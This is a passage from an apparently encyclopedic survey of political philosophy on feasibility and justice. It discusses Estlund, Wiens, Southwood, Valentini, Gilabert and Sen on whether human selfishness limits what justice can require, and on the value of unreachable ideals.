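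The accounts also differ on whether an agent's own psychology can limit what is feasible. When the question is what donor governments owe, none of the accounts lets them call the target infeasible merely because they are reluctant to pay. But if voters were so attached to their own money that no government could bring itself to try, Wiens and Southwood could count this as a limit on what is feasible, while the basic conditional probability account could not. A definition of feasibility alone therefore cannot settle how much of human selfishness is an inability to try, like a phobia, and how much is a mere preference, like preferring to play golf.

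The length of time allowed makes the largest difference to what counts as feasible. If the deadline is next year, people can hold most institutions and attitudes fixed and reach fairly similar verdicts. Over several centuries, almost every soft constraint might change, and Wiens's frontier becomes too uncertain to locate. Two people who agree about every present fact could then disagree enormously about the best feasible society, because only one of them expects today's institutions and motives to last.

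## Does human selfishness limit what justice can require?

Critics of socialism often say that it needs people to be less selfish than they will ever be. Many socialists reply that people might become more generous in a better society. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, instead grants for the sake of argument that people are selfish by nature, but denies that this would refute socialism or any other theory of justice. He rejects what he calls the "human nature constraint", which says that a theory is false if human nature will always keep people from doing what it requires. By "human nature" he means only what people can and can't motivate themselves to do. He agrees that a theory of justice must allow for other facts about people, such as ageing and the need for oxygen.

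### Messy Bill and the line behind him

Bill dumps his household rubbish by the road because that is easier than wrapping it up and putting it out for collection. He wishes he had more willpower, but he is too selfish to bring himself to do better. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness releases him from the duty to stop. Now Nina joins the queue behind Bill and makes the same plea, then Kim, and eventually everyone alive. Nina's case is exactly like Bill's, so she gets the same answer, and so does everyone behind her. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

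1. Bill cannot bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish, because he is selfish.
2. He ought to stop anyway.
3. If a motive does not release one person from a duty, it does not release him when everybody else has the same motive.
4. So even if all human beings were by nature as selfish as Bill, they could still have a duty to be less selfish.

Estlund sets aside phobias, compulsions, addictions and illness, some of which he allows may cancel a duty. He also accepts that a supposed duty may be false because it is too demanding. For example, a parent is allowed to read to her children at bedtime even when she could be earning more for the common good. But in his view this is because caring for her children is a good reason, not because most parents feel as she does. If being natural were enough to make a motive acceptable, cruelty would be acceptable if people were cruel by nature.

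Estlund uses the same reasoning against Rawls, who requires principles of justice to be ones that people could honestly promise to keep. Suppose talented people could not help resenting less talented people who were equally well off, and would stop supporting institutions that allowed this equality. The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would then have to choose principles that reward talent. Estlund accepts that this concession might be wise, but he finds it hard to believe that a society that made it would be perfectly just. Rawls might answer that he never gave weight to the reluctance of people who profit from clear injustice. But he would have to judge the resentful people's motive morally to extend that answer to them, and this is what Estlund recommends.

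### Typical and unalterable

Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, grants the three premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. He agrees that it makes no difference how many people are like Bill, but says that a typical trait is not necessarily part of human nature. For example, hardly anyone could bring themselves to turn up naked at the office, but this is because of social norms, and people could overcome their reluctance by spending time with naturists. Southwood proposes that a trait belongs to human nature only if there is little or nothing the person could have done to change it. If Bill had taken classes on dumping and read about the damage it does, and was still just as unable to stop, it would be much less obvious that he acts wrongly.

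Southwood therefore thinks human nature could limit what people ought to do but almost never does. A theory of justice might tell people to spend 25% of their leisure time helping the disadvantaged. Most could not bring themselves to do this now, but they could have taken steps to become less selfish, as Scrooge did in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Scrooge needed ghosts to change him, though, so his example is good evidence that selfish people can change but weaker evidence that they can do it without outside help. Still, critics of socialism rarely try to show that selfishness is unalterable in Southwood's sense, and technology may one day alter even deep traits.

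### When unwillingness becomes inability

Estlund grants that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, so he needs an account of ability on which Bill is able to stop. He proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. This resembles the conditional probability account of feasibility, but adds the condition that she not give up. If Bill set out for the bin every week and dropped his bag halfway there, he would fail only by giving up, so he is able to reach the bin.

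Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, argues that giving up sometimes does show inability. In his example, Danny starts a book, gives up after a week because writing is hard, and never thinks about it again. Claudia writes well and works for a year before despair and lack of confidence make her give up. She tries several more times with new ideas, and the same thing happens each time. Wiens says Danny may be able to write a book but Claudia can't. On his account, a person can do something only if repeated attempts in good faith would tend to succeed and success is likely enough. What people can do, and therefore what justice can require of them, thus depends partly on how likely they are to find the motivation.

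Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, thinks Wiens's account excuses too many people. Janna rightly believes that she ought to keep her money out of apartheid South Africa. She holds out for a long time, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars that she can afford to lose, and then gives in and invests. If she tried in good faith and this keeps happening, Wiens's account implies that she is unable to keep her money out and so has no duty to. Wiens (2016), in *Rejoinder to Estlund*, answers that we cannot infer that Janna is able from our belief that she has a duty, since we probably hold that belief only because we already assume she is able. This is a fair reply. He similarly objects that people readily agree that Bill ought to stop because they picture a man who isn't really trying.

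Estlund's objection about cruelty is harder to answer. If human beings sincerely and repeatedly tried not to be cruel but failed, Wiens's account would imply that they had no duty to stop. Wiens suggests that inability may cancel only duties to act, not duties to refrain. But standing by while someone is viciously ridiculed can also be cruel, as Estlund points out, and the duty not to be cruel in this way is a duty to act.

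Estlund uses the example of a very high ladder to distinguish unwillingness from inability. Most people climb the first few rungs easily. Further up, they very much do not want to continue, and we say that they can't bring themselves to go on. Estlund sees no reason yet to call them unable. Higher still, fear may stop them from thinking straight or make their muscles seize up, and then they may be unable to climb. So a motive, however strong, produces inability only by disrupting a person's capacity to think or act. Berg (2022), in *Which Limitations Block Requirements?*, rejects this kind of line. She argues that ordinary motivational limits can be genuine inabilities, just as a person may be unable to understand something however long she perseveres.

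On Estlund's account, someone who falls short of the highest standard may still deserve an excuse. If someone could save lives only by crossing a glass bridge, like the walkway 4,000 feet above the river in the Grand Canyon, and was too frightened to do it, she might deserve little blame. Estlund would say that she still ought to have crossed. Her excuse also depends on her other motives, and would be much weaker if she could bring herself to cross for a cat, or only for people of her own race.

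The difference between Estlund and Wiens matters less to the dispute about socialism than it seems to. Both think that people who give up as Danny does still have a duty, and a taxpayer who has never tried to live less selfishly is more like Danny than Claudia. Wiens's account would help the critics of socialism only if many people had repeatedly and sincerely tried to live less selfishly and had failed.

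### Would an incentive do it?

Stemplowska proposes a different test, the incentives account. An action is feasible for someone if some incentive would get her to do it. Bill would probably stop dumping his rubbish for £50 a week, so stopping is feasible for him. If no reward or threat would get a phobic man across the glass bridge, crossing is not feasible for him. The test is attractive partly because people can sometimes carry it out. Estlund mentions a doctor who can't bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen more patients, but would do it for slightly more pay. On the incentives account, the extra hours are clearly feasible for him.

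The test is less clear when the duty is to act without the incentive. If justice requires the doctor to work those hours for the same pay as everyone else, offering him more does not show that he can work them for equal pay. He might do it for public praise or to avoid disgrace, but then the test shows only that he can work for equal pay when he gets something else in return. A defender of the account could say that his response to the incentive is only evidence of an ability he would have without it. That seems right about his stamina and skill, but less clearly right about his capacity for generosity.

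Some incentives would work but would be monstrous. A state might end theft by cutting off thieves' hands. Estlund says that it must not do this, and that the theft it then has to tolerate is still unjust. People who call a reform infeasible often have this kind of harm in mind. Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, observes that few critics of anarchism think a stateless society is strictly impossible. They usually mean that a stateless society could not also provide personal safety or a fair distribution of goods. Similarly, someone who says that human nature makes equality infeasible may mean that only terror could enforce it. That is a serious objection to enforcing equality by terror, but it does not show that people are right to resist equality.

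### A levy that needs 70% of households to pay

The argument about Bill considers each person separately. This suits rubbish, because every bag does some harm whatever the neighbours do. But with many duties of justice, whether one person's contribution does any good depends on what others do. Suppose a town of 1,000 households needs a flood wall that costs £70,000, and the council asks each household for £100. At least 700 must pay, because an unfinished wall would not stop a flood, and the council cannot return money it has spent. Everyone knows that only 600 will pay.

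Whether the town is able to build the wall depends partly on the other 400:

| Households | Number | Able, if giving up does not count as inability | Able, if failing after repeated sincere efforts counts as inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will pay | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Have the money but can't be bothered | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Sincerely try every year, then lose their nerve | 270 | 270 | 0 |
| Do not have £100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
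| Total able to pay | 1,000 | 950 | 680 |

Estlund accepts that a society can meet a standard only if its members can do what it requires. On his account of ability, shown in the third column, enough households can pay, so the town may have a duty to build the wall and pay for it. On Wiens's account, shown in the last column, the town is 20 households short and has no such duty. The two accounts differ only on whether the 270 households can pay. If those households were merely selfish, like Bill, enough households could pay on both accounts.

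Ann is one of the 600. If she pays, she loses £100 and nobody gets a wall, so she has good reason to keep her money or spend it on sandbags. The length of the line now matters because it supports the plea that paying would do no good, though it still doesn't make selfishness a better excuse. Even a selfish household could truthfully say that paying would do no good, since its £100 would bring the number of payers to only 601.

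This is Enoch's objection to Estlund, applied to a whole town. When Ann decides what to do, her neighbours' refusal is a fact to plan around, like the height of the river. The council has to plan around it too, so it should probably ask for £100 and build a lower wall for £60,000. *Making sense of feasibility constraints (2024)* distinguishes other people's unwillingness, which it calls "Rubber Walls", from limits set by the laws of nature, resources and the agent's own abilities. Neighbours, unlike rivers, may respond to argument, and if Ann could persuade another 100 households to pay, she would have a strong reason to try. Estlund can accept all this advice and still say that the town as a whole is failing to do what it should.

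In Wiens's main political example, people hold back out of fear rather than selfishness. A ruthless dictator would fall if 2% of the population kept up a protest, but his subjects do not know this. Maggie is typical of the 2% most committed to removing him. She repeatedly resolves to confide in her husband or her closest friend, but each time she thinks of what could happen to her children and says nothing. Wiens concludes that her society is unable to build a democracy, and so has no duty to. Estlund would say that Maggie is able to speak unless fear has disabled her, but he adds that such a terrible risk may make speaking optional. They could therefore agree that she has no duty to speak. The case does little to support excusing households that can't be bothered to pay £100, because they face no such risk.

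### What people owe and what to do next

In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?* (2016), Southwood explains why such cases leave people torn. He imagines Pecunia, a materialistic country whose middle-class majority cannot bring themselves to work as hard for less money, so a progressive tax would fail to make the poor even modestly better off. Insisting that Pecunians ought to make the tax work seems unrealistic, but denying it seems to let them off too lightly. Southwood thinks two senses of "ought" are involved, one used in deliberating about what to do and the other, which he calls "hypological", used in holding people responsible. Pecunia's finance minister should not plan on work that nobody will do, but the poor may still hold the middle class responsible for not doing it.

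*How Do You Like Your Justice, Bent or Unbent? (2023)* argues that Estlund's quarrel with people who adapt justice to human motives is merely verbal. It says that they want principles that show how institutions should work, and that he gives them no reason to want something else. This is right about people who use "justice" to mean the best workable rules and admit that selfish people are still doing wrong. But some critics of demanding theories believe that if people are naturally selfish, the poor have no complaint against them. Estlund disagrees with those critics about what people owe each other, and they would still disagree if they used the word "justice" in the same way.

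### The camping trip

Selfishness is only one of the obstacles to a more equal society. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), Cohen describes friends on a camping trip who share their pots, fishing rods and food, and divide the chores so that everyone has a good time. If Harry, an excellent fisherman, demanded better fish than the others because of his talent, they would think him mean. Cohen expects that even people who oppose socialism would want to run the trip this way, and asks what prevents a whole society from living like this. People may be too selfish, or they may be generous enough but nobody knows how to organise an economy that runs on generosity.

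Cohen thought the main problem was that nobody knows how to organize an economy around generosity. Markets give selfish people a reason to produce what others will buy, but there is no equally good device for putting generosity to use. Even if everyone were generous, a planner would still not know how many boots to make, or in which sizes. If ignorance is the obstacle, people need experiments and better institutions rather than preaching and blame. Estlund's argument about Bill applies only to the part of the failure that comes from selfishness.

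Carens's scheme, in which people earn as much as they can and the state then equalises incomes, is meant to solve the problem of knowledge. Markets would still set prices and wages, so people could use wages to judge where their work was most useful. A programmer who earns £40,000 might see a vacancy at £60,000, which suggests that customers value the work there more. Moving would hardly change her own income, because the state would divide the extra £20,000 among millions of people. She would move because she thought she ought to contribute.

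The scheme therefore depends on the generosity that critics say people lack. If the programmer stays where she is because she likes the office, the wage signal has no effect. The scheme may also be too demanding for generous people. One reviewer complained that, under it, a composer whose great music did not sell would be failing in his social duty. According to Estlund, Carens conceded the point and revised his ideal so that people must contribute, but not necessarily as much as they can. Carens also thought that people might well learn to live this way if they grew up in a society that encouraged it.

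The philosopher Jason Brennan replied to Cohen in *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014), which parodies the camping trip. He describes a village of Disney characters who own farms and shops, trade honestly and help anyone in need. Brennan argues that Cohen compared socialism among kind people with capitalism among people as they are, and that if we imagine perfect people in one system, we should imagine them in the other. He thinks capitalism would then be better, because it would give people more room for their own projects and let anyone who wanted to live like Cohen's campers set up a commune.

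Brennan is right to compare the institutions with the same kind of people in each, because otherwise we can't tell whether the people or the institutions made the camping trip attractive. It is much less certain that his village is better. Cohen could answer that villagers who never used their talents or property to get more than their neighbours would end up sharing almost as much as the campers do. Brennan and Cohen would then disagree mainly about the value of private ownership, and that disagreement doesn't depend on how selfish people are.

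Someone who asks which system morally good people ought to build and live by should follow Brennan's rule and imagine good people in both systems. A government choosing economic policy for next year should also assume the same motives under both, but they should be the motives it expects people to have. It should predict how many programmers would turn down the better-paid job under Carens's tax, and how many employers would cheat their workers under a free market. Comparing the real failures of Soviet planning with a textbook market of honest traders would repeat Cohen's mistake with the systems reversed.

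## What is an unreachable ideal good for?

Suppose no society will ever live like the friends on Cohen's camping trip, because nobody will find a way to run an economy on generosity. People could still use the camping trip to judge real societies, to identify wrongs in their own, or to look for ways to make more of that way of life possible. They could also simply want to understand what justice is. Being out of reach is a serious defect only in an ideal that people intend to reach or rely on to decide what to do now.

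### Judging and prescribing

Valentini distinguishes evaluative theories, which classify states of affairs as good or bad, just or unjust, from normative theories, which specify what someone ought to do or may do. Tom's hunger on his island can be unjust under an evaluative theory even though nobody can reach him, because the theory doesn't require anyone to feed him.

Valentini concludes that feasibility objections succeed only against normative theories that claim to guide action effectively. A theory that demands global democracy this year fails, because nobody could bring it about however hard they tried. She suggests reading such theories more charitably, as evaluations of the world combined with a duty to do what one reasonably can towards a distant goal.

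She thinks that when people could meet a demand but probably will not, complaints about feasibility often conceal a moral disagreement. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people should give away all their surplus resources to relieve poverty. Critics who call this unrealistic may really believe that people are entitled to keep more for themselves and their families. We cannot tell whether Singer or his critics are right by forecasting how much people will give.

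Low compliance matters more when someone wants to turn a principle into law. According to revisionist theories of war, soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally do wrong when they kill soldiers on the other side. But most soldiers believe their own cause is just. If the law allowed only the just side to kill, both sides would claim the permission, and each might punish its prisoners as murderers. Revisionists therefore say they are describing the "deep" morality of war, and accept that the laws of war should take account of how soldiers will behave.

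Someone who defends a theory of global equality by calling it purely evaluative can no longer use the theory alone to tell any government what to do. Valentini expects many theorists to reject this defence because they study international politics in order to give advice.

In *Theory, Ideal Theory and the Theory of Ideals*, Hamlin and Stemplowska (2012) separate values from plans in another way, by distinguishing ideal theory from what they call the "theory of ideals". Someone working on the theory of ideals asks what equality or liberty is, and how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Ideal and nonideal theorists both ask which social arrangements would serve these values, under assumptions that vary in how favourable they are.

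Two people might disagree about whether equality requires equal incomes, or only that nobody can push anyone else around. They can argue about this without describing a perfect society, so their argument doesn't depend on whether one is possible. Their answer would help people judge real societies, although such judgements may also require a picture of the best one.

### Targets and wrongs

An ideal that nobody can reach is a poor goal. As Wiens argued, the best achievable society may look unlike the ideal, and moving part of the way towards an ideal can make things worse.

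A low chance of success is a different problem. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. You have one chance in 52, so it would be odd to say you are able to draw the card. But you still ought to try, since you have nothing to lose.

In politics, trying usually has downsides. Gilabert discusses strikers who must decide whether to ask for a 20% pay rise or a safer 10%. Suppose they have a 50% chance of winning the larger rise and a 90% chance of winning the smaller one, and get nothing if they fail. The larger demand would bring a slightly bigger rise on average, 10% against 9%. Workers who can barely feed their children still have good reason to ask for 10%, while better-paid workers might reasonably take the risk.

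An ideal can also help people decide which facts about their society are wrongs. In *Justice in Theory and Practice*, Laurence (2023) describes how the philosopher Tommie Shelby did this for poor, segregated black neighbourhoods in the United States. Social scientists had traced part of the residents' disadvantage to their own behaviour. A government might respond by penalising that behaviour, for instance by cutting the benefits of people who turn down menial jobs. Shelby asks what the residents would owe others in a just society, and how much of that they still owe in a society that treats them unjustly. If they have no duty to take the jobs, the policy is much harder to justify, even if it works.

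Here it matters why the ideal is out of reach. If better-off voters could accept a just society but never will, their refusal is a wrong that the ideal helps to identify, and lowering the standard until they met it would hide it. If nobody could ever create such a society, it would be harder to say who had wronged the residents.

Rawls and Shelby also use an ideal to judge how severe an injustice is, which affects how far people may go in resisting it. Some critics of ideal theory reply that severity does not depend on distance from an ideal. Suppose activists discover that a factory in their city uses forced labour. This might justify breaking in to free the workers. Now suppose they learn nothing new about the city but become convinced that in a perfectly just society people's incomes would not depend on their talents. Their city is further from the ideal than they had thought, but that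 alone hardly gives them a new right to break the law. The critics seem to be right about this case, because people can judge how badly the factory treats its workers without knowing what perfect justice requires.

### Duties to make more possible

Gilabert thinks that people who cannot yet satisfy a demanding principle may have "dynamic duties" to expand what they will be able to do later. He separates the question of whether I ought to bring something about if it is feasible for me from the question of whether I ought to bring it about given the limits I face now. If the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no, I may have a dynamic duty to change those limits, provided they are soft constraints such as laws and political cultures. Gilabert calls answers to the first question "evaluative", but they are still claims about what someone ought to do, so they are closer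 to Cohen's conditional principles than to what Valentini calls evaluation.

Gilabert wants to avoid both naive idealism, in which people pursue good outcomes with hardly any chance of success, and conservative realism, in which they treat things they could change as fixed. In other work on global justice, he stresses public deliberation, protest and experiments with institutions as ways for people to gain political power.

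The British campaign against slavery shows what carrying out such duties might involve. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Parliament had the power to free the enslaved people in Britain's colonies, and on Estlund's view its unwillingness was no excuse. The committee lacked that power and could only try to change what Parliament would do.

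Granville Sharp, one of the twelve, wanted to attack slavery itself, but the committee decided to begin with the slave trade, which looked easier to defeat. Thomas Clarkson travelled to the slave ports to collect evidence from sailors. In 1791 the House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's motion to abolish the trade by 163 votes to 88, and the next year campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions. In 1806 abolitionists won a law that stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies, partly by presenting it as a war measure against Britain's enemies. In 1807 the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to abolish the trade. Parliament voted to end slavery in most British colonies in 1833, after another mass campaign and a large uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica.

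If the committee had considered only what Parliament would accept in 1787, it would have had little to do. Its members collected evidence and organised petitions, which gave later campaigners opportunities that the committee had lacked. Wiens would not say this made emancipation feasible, because he counts an ideal as already feasible if some path leads to it. But he and Gilabert can agree that the committee could not achieve emancipation that year, and that a growing movement could achieve it within 46 years.

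Emancipation turned out to be achievable, so the case cannot show that a permanently unreachable ideal gives useful direction. But the campaigners could not have known in 1787 whether their ideal was achievable, which is a reason not to abandon a demanding principle too early. They also needed to know only that slavery was a terrible wrong, without agreeing on what a perfectly just Britain would be like. Dynamic duties therefore support holding demanding principles more than they support drawing up complete pictures of a just society.

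### Understanding justice for its own sake

An ideal might be worth understanding even if it helped nobody decide what to do. Estlund defends this possibility by attacking what he calls "practicalism", the view that understanding something has little or no value unless it has practical implications. He points out that many people value higher mathematics and cosmology for other reasons. Few people think astronomers wasted their time working out that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, even though knowing this changes almost nobody's plans.

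If practicalism is false, a theory of justice can have value even if nobody will act on it. Comparing it to mathematics or cosmology does not show what that value is, and Estlund thinks it may differ from theirs. On his "informed concern" account, it is good for a person to care about justice in a way that responds correctly to just and unjust things, which requires understanding what justice is.

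Imagine a woman too ill to vote, give money or influence anyone, who hears on the radio that her government has expelled an ethnic minority. Her opinion will change nothing, but it still seems better for her to recognise the expulsion as an injustice and care about it than to think the victims deserved it, and Estlund's account explains why.

But she does not need a theory of full justice to condemn the expulsion. She might need one to decide whether it is unjust that the surgeon who treats her earns ten times as much as the nurse. If the true theory condemns this difference, then on Estlund's account she is missing something if she thinks it is fair, even if no society will ever get rid of it. It is hard to say how much she is missing. Learning how hospitals exploit their cleaners would also inform her concern about justice, and someone else could use that knowledge to improve the cleaners'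 pay. The account gives philosophers a reason to study full justice, but not to study it before injustices like the cleaners' exploitation.

### Is political theory practical by nature?

Laurence sorts philosophers into three camps. Utopian practicalists, including Rawls and Laurence himself, hold that the theory of justice exists to guide political action and that thinking about a just society helps it do so. Anti-utopians such as Sen share the practical aim but do not think it requires an ideal. Anti-practicalists such as Cohen and Estlund deny that the theory has to guide action. Laurence's practicalism is only about the theory of justice, so he can agree with Estlund that cosmology is worth studying for its own sake.

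Laurence rejects the comparison between the two subjects. To call a practice unjust is to criticise it, and normally to call for it to change. Unlike a judgement about the age of a star, it also implies that some people have a grievance against others. He therefore thinks a principle of justice cannot ignore feasibility, because nobody has a grievance when others fail to do what they plainly cannot do.

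This objection is strong against Cohen but weaker against Estlund, who grants that justice does not require the impossible. If rich people could pay a fair tax but never will, the poor have a grievance against them even when there is no hope of change. Justice may always be about how people have reason to act, even if some truths about it don't help anyone decide what to do today.

Laurence also objects to Estlund's claim that hopelessness is no defect in a theory. If that were so, he argues, hopefulness would be no merit either, and could not even break a tie between two otherwise equally good theories. He proposes that we should want a theory of justice to be both morally sound and practicable, if we can have both. Estlund could reply that practicability may be a good reason to work with a theory without being evidence that it is true. For example, if a patient's symptoms fit two diseases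 equally well and only one is curable, her doctor has good reason to treat that one first, but no reason to think she is more likely to have it.

Some critics think that studying perfect justice does harm. The philosopher Charles Mills argued in 2005 that it serves the interests of privileged people, because philosophers who imagine a society without racism or exploitation ignore how both work in their own. The danger depends on how many philosophers study perfect justice. If only a few did, their colleagues could still study racism, but a profession that did little else might neglect racism badly.

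### Agreeing about justice and disagreeing about what to do

People who share a standard for evaluating outcomes may still disagree about every decision they face. Suppose three ministers agree that the present level of extreme poverty scores 0, a world without it scores 100, and removing part of it scores in proportion. They have one budget, which they could spend either on cash transfers that would certainly remove 30% of the poverty or on a campaign for a treaty that would end all of it if other countries signed and achieve nothing otherwise.

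| Minister | Chance that the treaty succeeds | Expected score of the treaty | Expected score of the transfers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 50 | 30 | Campaign for the treaty |
| Ben | 10% | 10 | 30 | Pay for the transfers |
| Chloe | 50% | 50 | 30 | Hold a referendum first |

Ada and Ben disagree about a fact, namely how other governments will behave. Chloe agrees with Ada about that, but thinks a government has no right to spend so much abroad without asking its voters. A fourth minister might accept all of Ada's figures and still choose the transfers, because he thinks it is wrong to gamble with the lives of people who are hungry now. We cannot tell from the scores which of them is right, and the same disagreements could return with every new budget.

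People who fully accept Rawls's principles can disagree in the same way about economic systems, including who should own the factories. Rawls thought that either a market economy with widely spread private property or a democratic form of socialism might satisfy his principles, depending on a country's history and circumstances.

People with different ideals can also support the same policy. A utilitarian who wants to reduce suffering and a libertarian who wants to compensate people for stolen land might both vote for the cash transfers. If the transfers failed because officials stole the money, both would have a reason to change their vote, but neither would have learned anything about what justice is.

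## Do we need to know the best society to compare imperfect ones?

A utilitarian and a libertarian can agree that cash transfers would be an improvement without agreeing on what a perfect world would be like. Sen thinks people can make most practical judgements about justice this way. Several philosophers reply that reformers who only look for the next improvement may choose changes that lead to a mediocre society. Reformers do sometimes need to look far ahead, but they can do that without knowing which society would be best. Knowing the best society matters mainly for judging how far another society falls short of it.

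### Mountains and paintings

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), which expands on his article *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006), Sen distinguishes two approaches. Philosophers who take the "transcendental" approach try to describe a perfectly just society, chiefly by describing its institutions. He places Hobbes, Rousseau, Kant and Rawls in this tradition. Philosophers who take the "comparative" approach, as he thinks Adam Smith, Mary Wollstonecraft and Karl Marx did, compare societies that already exist or could feasibly emerge. Sen claims that identifying the perfectly just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing policies or institutions.

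Sen uses analogies to argue that we don't need to know the best society to compare imperfect ones. In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture he gave while writing the book, Sen (2008) points out that we can compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world. A surveyor can measure both from sea level and find that McKinley is about 300 metres higher. Similarly, someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dali gains nothing from learning that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world.

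Some comparisons do depend on an ideal. To judge which of two hand-drawn circles is rounder, we compare both with a true circle. Justice may be partly like roundness, since people who think justice requires equal shares will measure injustice by how far shares are from equal. But they need only the idea of an equal share, not a description of a perfectly just society.

People who agree completely about the ideal can still disagree about which imperfect arrangement is better, so the ideal alone may not be enough to rank them. Suppose three people share £12, and all agree that £4 each would be perfectly equal. In one arrangement they get £1, £5 and £6, and in another they get £2, £2 and £8. The first is closer to equality if we measure the gap between the richest and the poorest, which is £5 in the first and £6 in the second. The second is closer if we measure how far the poorest person falls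 below an equal share, which is £3 in the first and £2 in the second.

The problem is worse for whole societies because they can fall short in many respects at once. One may restrict free speech while another neglects its poor, and we cannot learn which fault is worse by picturing a society with neither. Resemblance to the ideal can also be misleading. As Sen notes, a person may like red wine best and still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine.

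Sen exaggerates the difference between his approach and Rawls's. He asks us to compare the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country if everyone were insured but nothing else had changed. He thinks a transcendental theory can only classify both as "not just". But Rawls's difference principle favours the arrangement that gives the worst off more, and Rawls judged institutions by how far they departed from his principles. Sen acknowledges that some arguments in transcendental theories also help with comparisons. He could still reply that such comparisons use Rawls's principles, and that Rawls's description of a perfectly just society adds nothing to them.

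### Rankings with gaps

Sen also doubts that impartial people would agree about which society is perfectly just. He imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla made it. A utilitarian might favour Anne, an egalitarian Bob and a libertarian Carla. Each child's claim has an impartial reason behind it, and Sen sees no way to dismiss any of them without being arbitrary.

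We can still make some comparisons. Suppose a fourth child, Dan, also wants the flute, but he cannot play it, has plenty of toys and did nothing to make it. Each of the other three children has a stronger claim than Dan on at least one of the three grounds and a weaker claim on none. So we can rank all three above Dan without ranking them against one another. Sen calls a ranking with gaps like this a partial ordering.

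Some gaps in a ranking exist because we lack information, and research might fill them. According to Sen, others would remain even if we had all the facts, because the competing considerations cannot be fully reconciled. He accepts these gaps because they don't affect many important comparisons. A famine that a government could have prevented is unjust on almost any account of justice. To complete the ranking, we would have to claim to know how Anne's skill weighs against Carla's work. We may not know that, and we don't need to know it to reject Dan.

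A series of comparisons may never lead to a best society. Sen notes that it is sure to do so only if there are finitely many options, we can compare every pair, and the ranking is consistent, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The gaps matter more when they occur in ordinary politics. Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, compares two welfare states. The first has low taxes and plenty of jobs, but many workers are poor and exploited. The second has high taxes, a decent minimum wage and unemployment benefits, so fewer people are poor but more are stuck without work. Robeyns says that people decide which is more just by appealing to principles such as equality of opportunity, which she counts as transcendental. They clearly need principles here, but they can judge whether poverty or long-term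 unemployment is worse, and defend how they weigh the two values involved, without describing a society free of both problems. Sen does not reject principles, so this argument refutes him only if every principle includes a description of a perfect society.

### Taking the wrong path

Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, observes that Sen wants to do without an ideal both as a basis for judging societies and as a goal to pursue. His mountain analogy supports dropping the ideal as a basis for judgment better than it supports dropping it as a goal. We can tell which of two peaks is higher without knowing which peak is the highest of all, but someone choosing a path to climb also wants to know where it leads.

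Simmons takes up this point on behalf of Rawls, arguing that the relative height of two lower peaks settles which to climb only if both are on equally feasible routes to the highest. If one leads to a dead end, climbing it may be a mistake. The political philosopher Adam Swift similarly warns that a climber who always takes the path that goes up may not get as high as she could. But Swift also thinks philosophers can help with policy by working out which values matter and using them to rank the options that social scientists consider feasible, which is close to what Sen recommends.

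Robeyns illustrates the objection with numbers. Suppose a fully just society scores 100 and ours scores 50. We can move to B, which scores 70, or to S, which scores 55. If we compare only these two, we will choose B. But the best society we can reach from B scores 80, whereas from S we could go on to T, which scores 95, so choosing the larger improvement now leaves us 15 points worse off later.

Sen's own case of medical insurance might work like this. A government could help uninsured people buy private policies, which would do a lot of good quickly. Insurers and their customers might then have so much to lose from a public system that no later government could create one, even if it would be fairer. A smaller public scheme for children might do less good at first but be easier to expand.

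Robeyns concludes that we need a complete "navigation map" that includes our ultimate goal, and therefore a transcendental theory. Her example supports the need for a map, but not the need to include the ultimate goal in it. The choice between B and S depends on the scores of C and T, the societies we can reach from them, and not on what the society that scores 100 is like or whether it is possible. Sen could accept the example and say that we should compare whole paths, one from B to a society that scores 80 and one from S to a society that scores 95. He already wants to judge outcomes together with the processes that lead to them.

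This answer makes the comparative approach much more demanding. We can fairly easily predict what happens when a government insures more people next year, but it is much harder to predict what will be politically possible forty years later. Gilabert finds Sen's contrast between the two approaches unconvincing. He thinks philosophers should keep developing ambitious theories of justice while paying careful attention to whether people could put them into practice. This seems right as far as it goes, since people can't compare a distant option that nobody has thought of.

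Robeyns agrees with Sen that philosophers spend too much time on perfect justice, and says they should work more with policy researchers to reduce actual injustice. Bertram replied in a comment on her post that this misdescribes the profession, because followers of Rawls already have very practical aims, even when they write abstractly. He added that British universities were already under pressure to fund research with a practical payoff. Both could be right, since Robeyns objects to which work brings prestige, while Bertram is partly describing which work gets funded.

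### Gaus's landscape

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus developed the mountain metaphor into a model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Each possible society, which he calls a "social world", has a score for how just it is and a position that depends on how similar it is to other worlds. Neighbouring worlds might differ only in their rate of income tax, while distant ones might differ in who owns property, how people choose governments and how they bring up children. The worlds form a landscape in which more just societies are higher up.

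Gaus needs both features to explain how an ideal could guide reform. If we knew only the scores, we could compare our options and choose the one with the highest score, as Sen suggests. An ideal gives us a direction only if it can be worth moving to a world more like it, even when that world is no more just than our own.

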